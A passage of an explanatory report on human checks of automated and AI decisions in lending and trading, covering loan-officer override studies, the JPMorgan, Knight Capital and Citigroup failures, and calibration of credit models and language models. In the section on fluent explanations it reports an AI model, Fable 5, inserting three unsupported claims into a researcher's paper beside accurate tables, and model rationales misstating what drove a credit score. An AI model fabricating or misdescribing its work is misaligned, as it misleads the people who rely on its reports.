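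After the pandemic began, defaults on automated loans rose relative to those on loans handled by underwriters. Underwriters had reduced loan amounts and shortened terms, while the automated systems seem to have changed little. Khoei thinks underwriters also discounted credit scores that payment relief had inflated, and anticipated layoffs in the industries most affected. Lenders that used both methods moved only a small amount of work to their underwriters, who had little spare capacity, and hiring more was slow. Fully automated lenders, which had no underwriters to move work to, did worse relative to mixed ones, mainly among borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores.

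### Giving lenders more room to adjust a score

The studies by Jansen and Khoei compare people to software working alone, but a bank that already has a good model needs to know what a person adds to it.

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested whether human reviewers improve on a model's decisions, using 428 firms that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All of them got risk scores and recommended credit limits from Credit2B, a credit information company whose neural network predicted which customers would pay late. In late November 2018, a random half of the firms also got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the model's figure. Neither group knew about the experiment.

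The slider changed how firms allocated credit among their customers, but not how much they lent in total. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's, and their customers' credit scores improved by 2 to 3 points more on a scale of 0 to 100.

Almost all of this improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies, or for private ones with a Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn page. A supplier who talks to a small customer every week probably knows things about it that are missing from the model's data, but the model seems to have had enough data on the more visible firms to make that knowledge redundant.

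Discretion made payment worse where several suppliers were competing for the same customer. But orders grew much faster at the firms with the slider, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. A model trained only to predict late payment can't make that trade-off, and a bank that judged these overrides only by defaults would miss the reason for them.

Many control firms already departed from the model's limits, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. It was also short, and Costello and colleagues did not register their subgroups in advance, though a later check with a data-driven method gave the subgroups some support.

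### Loan officers who have the last word

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Its loan officers made the lending decisions until 2020, when an AI system began making them alone. The company brought people back in mid-2023, partly because a new 24% cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky borrowers more and partly because it wanted a broader range of customers.

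Under the new arrangement, the AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan and at what amount, interest rate and term. The company then randomly assigns the case to a loan officer, who spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee handling the application. The officer makes the final decision and writes down the reasons. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

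The officers' decisions differed greatly from the AI's recommendations. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of these loans. On average, the officers lent ¥161,846 at 14.5% interest, while the AI recommended ¥126,947 at 18.2%. Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned ¥13,153 per loan, compared with ¥12,109 if the company had followed the AI. But the officers reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

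The written reasons allowed Chen and colleagues to look at what the officers knew. The table converts some of their estimates into yuan, compared with loans where the circumstance was absent:

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Change in the officer's contribution per ¥10,000 borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | 12.7% | +¥46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or an odd cash flow | 15.0% | +¥44 |
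| A client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | 34.3% | +¥22 |
| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours | 25.6% | −¥23 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −¥48 |
| Officer was behind colleagues on loans approved | 41.1% | −¥70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −¥100 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −¥147 |

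The officers did better when they had learned something in the meeting, and worse when they were busy, under pressure to approve more loans, or dealing with someone from their home area. Chen and colleagues attribute the results for repeat document requests and for borrowers with other loans to algorithm aversion, and one officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". But borrowers with several loans are also harder to assess, so the largest loss in the table may reflect the officers' limited ability as much as their distrust of the model.

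In July 2024 the company began to evaluate officers on the default rate of their loans as well as the number. Afterwards, information about family support and business prospects added more value, and shared origins did less damage. But Chen and colleagues attribute larger losses to algorithm aversion and fatigue after the change. Making officers answer for bad loans may have led them to trust their own judgment more, even when they should have trusted the AI.

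### How far to trust the Chinese estimate

The ¥12,109 figure is a calculation, because nobody saw what would have happened if the company had followed the AI. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the AI recommended a credit limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8% and the officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew ¥100,000, and the lender made ¥5,933. Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much with half the limit, earning the lender ¥3,491, so the officer appears to have added ¥2,442.

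But the AI's limit would have allowed him to draw the full ¥100,000. If he had, the higher interest rate would have earned about ¥6,980, and the officer's decision would have cost the lender roughly ¥1,050. Chen and colleagues found that borrowing rose almost in step with the limit, which supports their assumption. However, officers may also give higher limits to people who plan to borrow more. When they assumed that people borrow the same amount whatever the limit, only two of their five measures of soft information still showed a significant benefit, while all three measures of bad incentives still showed harm.

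*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Liu, 2026), a published discussion by the researcher behind the 2022 study, objects most to how they handle defaults. They assume that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's. But a larger loan can itself push someone into default, so this assumption hides the cases where the officer did the most harm by lending more than the AI would have. It also gives the AI no credit for deciding to reject a borrower who later defaulted.

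Chen and colleagues got similar results from loans without defaults. They also report that the lender, which operates in a country without personal bankruptcy, recovers nearly all the money it lends, partly by contacting borrowers' relatives and acquaintances. That makes generous lending unusually safe for this company. A bank with ordinary losses might well lose money if its officers raised loan amounts as freely.

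Applicants the officers rejected are also missing, because privacy law stops the company from keeping their data. The company told Chen and colleagues that officers rarely reject someone the AI has approved. Liu suggests that the company count these rejections, which would matter little below 5% but would require much stronger caveats on the conclusions at 20% to 30%.

### Newer evidence and a trial under way

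*Second Opinions* avoids some of these problems. LendingClub, an American online lender, picks some borrowers at random for verification, which lets a person review the AI's decision. Among borrowers with identical recorded profiles, those who went through review paid significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' rate changes also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the AI's own predictions. Higher rates can cause defaults, but the researchers conclude that the reviewers spotted risks the AI missed. This is good evidence that the reviewers had useful information, though it doesn't show that the review earned more than it cost.

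In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), information systems researcher Tian Lu describes another field experiment with loan officers, in which disagreeing with the algorithm sometimes led to better outcomes for both lenders and borrowers.

A larger test is under way in commercial banking. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) describes a registered trial with 200 loan officers and a planned 5,000 applications. Half the officers work without AI, and the other half use one of two versions of an AI assistant. The researchers built the assistant by training general-purpose AI models on the bank's past lending. They record the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final action, which would let them see whether the advice officers reject is right or wrong. The intervention was due to end in September 2026, but the trial runs until September 2027 and has no published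 results yet. Its main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans, so it won't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Stock analysts

Analysts' earnings forecasts can be tested more fairly than loan officers' decisions, because the company later publishes its actual earnings whatever anyone predicted. Sean Cao and colleagues (2024) built an AI analyst and a second version that also used human analysts' forecasts as an input. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the human forecasts helped most for companies with thinly traded shares, many intangible assets such as patents and brands, volatile earnings or a high risk of distress.

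This resembles Costello's finding, since the standard data contain less information about such companies. But here the software produced the final forecast and set the weight given to people's input. A bank could do the same by having officers record what they learned for the model to use. That would keep their information while limiting the damage from their fatigue, loyalties and sales targets.

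### Human-AI pairs against the better of the two alone

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in many fields from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

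| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

The last two rows are the most useful for a bank. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with one study that used the same design for different tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people only 55%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of judges' use of risk scores, also cites an experiment in which recommendations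 improved people's predictions, but the algorithm still did much better.

Average results have been similar with better AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the smaller set of results that also tested AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this is a correlation across studies and may have other causes.

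One exception is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which found that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. It attributed good results to drawing out the model's knowledge and checking it for errors. GPT-4o is now an old model, and stronger models make fewer errors for people to catch.

The benchmark is also hard to beat. Choosing the better performer after seeing the results favours whichever was lucky, and a bank often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its model will do better on next year's loans. Most participants in these experiments also couldn't call or visit a customer. The averages are a good reason to doubt that review helps when the reviewer sees only what the model sees, but they are much weaker evidence about officers who gather new facts.

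### Why the lending studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they differ in what counts as a difficult case. Jansen and colleagues measured complexity by how hard it was to predict default from recorded data. Such a case may include plenty of facts that interact in complicated ways, and software is better at combining them. Costello's opaque companies were difficult because few facts were available, and people could supply some. A bank that sends all its "hard cases" to staff will mix the two kinds. Review may change little where people have no extra facts to supply. In the German savings bank experiment, which tested investment advice rather than lending decisions, Yang and colleagues found that giving bankers the final say neither harmed the advice nor made it measurably more accurate. The bankers probably knew little about the investments that the AI did not.

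Underwriters who make worse decisions than a model overall can still improve on its decisions if they know of a few borrowers it has assessed wrongly. The car loan experiment is therefore a good reason not to replace software with people, but it doesn't show that human checks are unnecessary.

The car lender's system dates from 2013 and Credit2B's from 2017, and the Chinese lender's AI relies on methods designed for structured data. Current language models can read a letter about a lawsuit or a local news story. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to sort the officers' comments by topic, so software can use some soft information once somebody has written it down. People's remaining contribution is probably to obtain that information, by asking awkward questions and judging whether the answers are honest. AI agents may take over some of that work too, but none of these studies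 tested whether they can.

### Do overrides widen the gaps between groups?

The effect of overrides on disparities depends partly on the model's errors. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lending platform. The platform's model did not use race or gender, as fair lending law requires, yet it overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. A loan officer who offered better terms to women the model had rated too risky would have made lending fairer to them and more profitable. Correcting the error for Black borrowers would have meant giving them worse terms, which could widen a gap that already exists elsewhere in society.

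Reviewers don't usually know which way a model errs. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as lenders, with an AI predicting which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Bank officers who are paid by loan performance may therefore avoid explanations that could reveal a model's bias.

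Overrides can also introduce new disparities. Officers at the Chinese lender made worse decisions for the company when they dealt with people from their own province, which looks like favouritism. The soft information that raised profits there may also favour people who already have advantages, since a borrower with prosperous children or a well-placed friend has more to tell the officer. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who mostly disregarded a biased AI still picked up some of its bias.

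None of the field studies of overrides described here measured whether the overrides widened or narrowed gaps by race or gender. A bank could find out by comparing how often officers override rejections and approvals for each group, and how the resulting loans perform. It would not know whether the applicants its officers rejected would have repaid unless it approved a small random sample of them and accepted the losses.

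## What do trading and risk-model failures show about human checks?

In three well-documented trading failures, people had warnings in time to prevent or reduce the losses and did not act on them. At JPMorgan in early 2012, managers adopted a new risk model under which they were no longer in breach of their limits. At Knight Capital that August, staff spent 45 minutes looking for a fault while the software kept trading. At Citigroup in 2022, a trader clicked past 711 warnings. None of these cases involved AI. JPMorgan's model ran on spreadsheets, and the other two firms used trading software that followed fixed rules.

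### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also bet on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bets grew so large that other traders nicknamed one member of the team the London Whale. The bank lost about $6.2 billion on these bets in 2012.

Banks limit such bets partly by *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely (at JPMorgan, on about one trading day in twenty). In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for several days. According to a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, managers temporarily raised the limit, then brought in a new model that cut the office's VaR overnight from $132 million to $66 million. That ended the breach,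 and the traders kept adding to their positions.

JPMorgan's internal inquiry found an arithmetic mistake in the new model. The model's designer meant to measure rate movements by dividing the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the correct answer is 0.2/2.1, or about 9.5%, while the spreadsheet gives 0.2/4.2, or about 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the mistake halved every measured movement and made the market look much calmer than it was.

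The bank's staff had weeks to notice that something was wrong. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of the year. Another of the bank's measures projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to its actual loss, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figures as garbage. The office therefore trusted the model that let it keep trading over the one that gave it reason to stop. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed a similar tendency, with much less at stake.

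In late March the head of the office ordered the traders to stop. By then the positions were too large to sell quickly, and most of the loss came afterwards. In May the bank switched from the new model back to the old one, which nearly doubled its VaR figure for the first quarter.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it joined a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The US securities regulator's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), traces the trading failure that day to a technician having installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market.

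The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending new orders to the market long after it had bought or sold enough.

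The system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

Staff could have caught the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

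When trading opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen raised no alarm and did not show the limit, so staff had to know the figure already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Several kinds of trade ended up in that account, which made it hard to tell where the position was coming from.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC found that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

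Knight lost a lot of money while its staff diagnosed the fault, but it is understandable that nobody disconnected it from the market at once. Disconnecting a big broker also stops its legitimate business, and an engineer may have to do it before she understands the fault. She is much more likely to act if her employer has already told her that she may, and at what point she must.

Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

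### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Citigroup's London trading arm had many more safeguards than Knight. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, a trader there wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

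The trader did check the size, but an outside data feed had failed and the software used −1 as the price of the index. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, the expected number apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

Next, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The list mixed *soft blocks*, which a trader can override, with *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot. One soft block warned about the total size of the basket. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks, reports that this warning was at the bottom of the list. Because data was missing, it did not give the total. The trader overrode all the soft blocks, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that did show a total, of about $196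 billion.

The FCA's figures allow a rough account of where the $444 billion went:

| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them before they left the trader's system | $248bn |
| The next system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | $163bn |
| The trader cancelled them | $24.6bn |
| Citigroup sold the shares | $1.4bn |

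Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order, but the rest was still around 450 times what the trader had meant to sell. Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion, largely because its software was spreading the sales over the whole day. Even so, a broad index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

Two teams should have been watching. The first team was covering for the desk that normally monitored such orders, which was on leave, and did not escalate any of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had dropped, while the alerts about their own firm's orders were on their monitoring system. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 main suspension alerts. That team emailed the first team 20 minutes after the trader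 had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake while checking a junior colleague's work in a separate risk system. The system should have shown a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising share prices, but it showed an $800 million bet on falling prices that was growing rapidly. This display alerted the trader when the pop-up had not, probably because it showed the order's effect and plainly contradicted what the trader expected. Cancelling the order took several attempts, and it ended 14 minutes after it had started.

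### Too many alerts, and sometimes none

*Alert fatigue* is the habit of dismissing warnings because most earlier ones did not matter. Citigroup had evidence of it well before 2022. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up and missed a warning that the software was applying price limits the trader had not asked for. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader indicated that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. A few months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody was checking whether traders had good reasons to override soft blocks.

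Neither regulator establishes what the trader was thinking in May 2022, so alert fatigue is an inference, though a likely one. It may not be the whole explanation, because the trader also accepted the final confirmation, a short message showing a single total more than 3,000 times the intended amount. Someone who has just checked a figure and found it correct may not read the next one carefully.

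When a firm has too many alerts, ranking them by size might be safer than filtering them. Citigroup's filter removed nearly all the alerts that mattered. In May 2018, one of the bank's desks was working through alerts in the order they arrived, with nothing to show which were large or linked. The exchange had rejected both halves of a client's trade, a purchase and a matching sale. Staff saw the alert for the purchase and resubmitted part of the order, but they did not see the alert for the sale until the auction had closed. The purchase pushed up the share price, and when it fell back the next morning, Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

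The opposite problem, an error of omission, occurred in May 2021, when Citigroup's software began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange noticed, but Citigroup's own monitors did not, because a software bug had switched off the control that would have alerted them. The firm generated more than a million orders before its staff stopped the system.

### Hard limits and kill switches

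Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The London desk had no such block until Citigroup added one 11 days after the error. A block like New York's would have cancelled the whole $444 billion order, however tired or distracted the trader was. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

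People set hard limits beforehand, when they have time to think, but their judgement can still be wrong. Citigroup's London desk had a hard block of $2 billion on each share in a basket, which the FCA considered too high to be effective. The firm later cut it to $250 million. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years.

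A limit is also of little use if the people it restrains can change it. In another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes were increases, so most probably did no harm, but the firm could not rely on a limit that traders changed so freely. Similarly, JPMorgan's managers raised the VaR limit and then replaced the model that measured VaR.

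No limit catches every mistake. If the Citigroup trader had entered $580 million instead of $58 million, a $4 billion block would have let the order through. A much lower block would catch more mistakes, but it would also stop genuine trades, and staff would soon ask for exceptions.

British rules also require firms that trade by algorithm to have *kill functionality*, which lets them cancel all unexecuted orders immediately. This helps only if somebody quickly decides to use it. Knight had an automatic version that shut down certain trading strategies when their losses passed a limit, but the system that sent out its orders had nothing similar. An automatic stop is most useful where losses build up faster than people can find the cause, as they may with AI agents that make payments. But it can't undo completed trades. Knight still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its orders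 stopped, and JPMorgan's losses kept growing for months.

### Successful checks leave few records

Regulators write long public reports about disasters, so these cases show how human checks can fail but not how often they do. New York's hard block may have stopped dozens of typing errors in nine years without anyone outside Citigroup hearing of them. Errors caught by an employee who notices an odd figure and phones a colleague may also go unreported. In hindsight, a second technician could surely have spotted the missing code at Knight, as the SEC pointed out, but nobody knows how many such double-checks find nothing.

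These errors were also unusually visible. They led to enormous orders, sudden price movements or breached limits, and people still reacted too slowly or not at all. Reviewers would have much less to notice if an AI system slightly underestimated the risk of thousands of loans.

A firm can learn more from its own near misses, including mistakes that staff or software caught in time. In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority asked trading firms to use records of near misses to decide which manual controls to automate first. In January 2022, three months before the $444 billion order, the regulator told Citigroup that the firm's self-assessment had not mentioned near misses.

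## How can a firm tell when a model is overconfident?

A firm can compare the probabilities a model gave with what later happened. This works well for card fraud, where results arrive quickly and in large numbers, but less well for loans that take years to go bad, applicants the bank turned away, and losses that almost never occur. Language models add another problem, because in recent tests on financial documents their stated confidence was almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

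### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a model rates 1,000 loans at a 2% risk of default. If it is well calibrated, about 20 will default. If 50 default, the model was overconfident, because it gave each borrower a 98% chance of repaying and only 95% did. If the true risk were 2% and borrowers defaulted independently, 50 defaults would almost never happen by chance. But one factory closure can make many borrowers default together, so a single bad year is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks.

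At the bank in the earlier examples, which earns €600 on a good loan and loses €6,000 on a bad one, these loans still earn an average of €270 each, instead of the expected €468. Overconfidence does more damage near the cutoff. If the model understates every risk by the same factor, the bank automatically approves loans rated at 6% that really carry a 15% risk, and it loses an average of €390 on each.

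The most widely used measure, according to Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, is *expected calibration error* (ECE). An analyst sorts the loans into bands by predicted risk and finds the gap between the predicted and actual default rates in each band. She then averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the loans:

ECE = Σ (loans in band ÷ all loans) × |actual rate − predicted rate|

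| Predicted risk | Loans | Defaults | Actual rate | Gap (points) | Share of loans × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 600 | 72 | 12% | 7 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 400 | 88 | 22% | 12 | 2.4 |

The last column adds up to 6 percentage points, or an ECE of 0.06.

This model still puts the borrowers in the right order, since each band defaults more often than the one above it. Lenders usually measure ranking by the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged but make the calibration much worse. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model that had an excellent AUC of 0.954 but missed their own threshold for acceptable calibration. Conversely, a model that gave all 2,000 borrowers in the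 table a 10.5% risk, their average default rate, would have an ECE of zero but be no help in choosing between them.

The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with default counted as 1 and repayment as 0. Lower scores are better, but a score means little without a comparison. *CredWise* (2026) tested a credit model on loans from 2018. The model's raw probabilities scored 0.216, which was worse than the 0.133 from giving every borrower that year's average default rate.

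All these measures need many outcomes. If 2 out of 40 loans default, the observed rate is 5%, but the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Chatterjee and Barber point out that guaranteeing an accurate estimate of ECE requires assumptions about the data. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated credit files with known default probabilities. Even these true probabilities appeared to have some calibration error when measured across groups of borrowers, because the sample was limited. A bank should therefore estimate how much error could arise by chance alone before attributing it to the model.

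### Why financial models become overconfident

Lenders train credit models on the people they lent to, because nobody else had a chance to repay or default. Suppose 1,000 applicants look the same on paper, and loan officers interview them and approve the 400 who make a good impression. Of those 400, 3% default, while 12% of the other 600 would have defaulted. A model trained on the 400 will estimate a 3% risk of default for this kind of applicant. If the bank then replaces the interviews with the model and lends to all 1,000, 8.4% will default.

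Testing the model on past borrowers won't reveal the mistake, because the test also leaves out rejected applicants. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi and Lessmann (2024) inferred how some of these applicants would have behaved and added them to the training data, but this improved credit models only modestly. They found it much more promising to correct for the missing applicants when evaluating a model.

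A model's predictions also reflect the economy of the years covered by its training data. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) separates changes in who applies from changes in how often people default, such as a rise after a recession. The meaning of the data can change as well. In Khoei's study of car loans, payment relief during the pandemic may have inflated credit scores, making borrowers with a given score riskier than those with the same score before.

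Rare losses give a model little to learn from. A bank with 2,000 loans that each have a 0.1% annual risk of default will have no defaults in about one year in seven, and a model fitted to data from such a year could estimate the risk as zero. Rare events can also lead a model to overstate risk. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study of road-crash reports, considers models that give probabilities only in fixed steps. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent and the smallest step above zero is 1%, the model can be calibrated only if it rates at least 90% of payments at exactly zero.

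A model's decisions affect the data it later learns from. If a fraud model blocks most payments to newly opened accounts, few of those payments will end in a loss. A bank that then retrains the model on recorded losses may teach it that such payments are safe. A lending model that wrongly rates taxi drivers as high risk will keep doing so, because the bank rejects them and never sees them repay.

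### Language models' confidence on financial tasks

A credit model calculates a probability from past loans. A language model usually gives a confidence figure only when asked, and writes it as part of its answer.

*Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (Choi, George and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 50 questions about American companies' annual reports, in four languages. The models got 80% right. Their confidence averaged 90% on the wrong answers, less than three points below their average on the right ones. More reasoning widened the gap for GPT-5.1, but it was still under seven points.

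In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models a harder test, with 41 questions about invented finance and insurance files. The models were GPT-5.6-sol, Fable 5, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Muse-Spark 1.2. When the researcher hid the relevant documents among irrelevant ones, GPT-5.6-sol was at least 90% confident in nearly all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98%, but 81% were right. Fable 5's confidence was closer to its accuracy, with average confidence of 94% and 89% right. Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers had confidence of at least 80%. That share falls to about half under a provisional regrading, so it is a rough figure from a small test.

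Results on forecasting are mixed:

- *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Every model was overconfident. The ECE ranged from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2-XHigh, which did the most reasoning.
- Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 without access to outside information. Their Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for someone who gave every question the same average probability. The newer versions did no better than the older ones.
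- *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that all the models it selected were better calibrated than the market.

The information the models received may explain part of the difference. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) had models predict which words executives would use on earnings calls. The forecasts were better calibrated when the models started from the market's probability.

Dai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on credit. They gave 16 models 25 simulated company files with outcomes, then asked for the probability that other simulated companies would default. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true probabilities. "Decision models", which return a probability instead of text, were much cheaper and produced most of the best results for a given price. These findings may not carry over to real borrowers, because the simulated files follow fixed rules and real borrowers may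 not. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that one of these decision models, Jev, was well calibrated on general tasks such as sorting and moderating text.

A language model's overconfidence varies with the difficulty of the task, so a bank can't correct for it with one fixed adjustment. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found them most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. Developers have also released newer versions of many of the models in these studies, so a bank needs to test the version it uses on its own documents. Testing is especially important for trading agents, because their confidence often determines how much they buy. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that confidence did not track performance in Alpha Arena, a trading contest between language models.

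### Errors behind fluent explanations

A written explanation can sound right but misdescribe the decision. Pratama and Tseng gave a language model the four factors that had most influenced a credit score and asked for a short rationale. In the case they audited, the rationale said three factors had raised the applicant's risk when they had lowered it. They used phi-2, a small, old model, and a current one would probably make this mistake less often. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a financial classification study in which models' explanations of which inputs mattered did not match what had driven their answers.

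Fable 5, which Sánchez used to help write his paper, gave him accurate tables of results and three unsupported claims about how the study worked, all in the same confident tone. When he challenged it, it replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is a single case, but it shows why a reviewer who checks a few numbers in a credit memo should not assume that the surrounding text is sound.

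A model may be confident in an answer without having used the evidence. Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding*, tested five fairly small models that read images: Gemma-3-27B, DeepSeek-VL2, InternVL3.5-14B, LLaVA-NeXT-13B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They replaced financial charts with random images and looked for answers that still began the same way, which suggests that the model had ignored the chart. In one set of 14,736 such answers, 42% were right, but the models' confidence averaged 91% when they were asked to check them.

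### Recalibration and back-testing

*Recalibration* corrects a model's probabilities without changing its ranking. The bank takes loans that the model did not train on, compares predicted with actual default rates, and fits a curve that converts the predicted rates into the actual ones. For the loans in the table, the curve would turn 2% into 5%, 5% into 12% and 10% into 22%. *CredWise* did this for its credit model and cut the ECE from 0.286 to 0.059. The Brier score improved from 0.216 to 0.127, only slightly better than the 0.133 from predicting the average default rate for every loan.

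Recalibration corrects a consistent tendency to set probabilities too high or too low. It doesn't help the model tell good borrowers from bad ones, and any gaps in the loan data used to fit the curve carry over into the corrected probabilities. It would also do little for the language models that Choi and colleagues tested. Those models were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, so an accurate correction would assign nearly every answer a confidence of about 80%, and a reviewer still would not know which answers to check.

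*Back-testing* means running a model on past cases in time order, training it only on data that would have been available at the time. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) measures a credit model's AUC, ECE and Brier score separately for each year, which can expose a bad year that a long-run average would hide. Back-tests catch models that only fit their training data. They don't cover rejected applicants or kinds of crisis that aren't in the records, and for three-year loans, the newest ones that can be fully tested were made three years ago.

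Back-tests are also less reliable for language models, because their training data may include the outcome. A model asked to "predict" a 2023 bank failure may be repeating information from that data. Li and colleagues therefore reported separate results for events after the models' training data ended.

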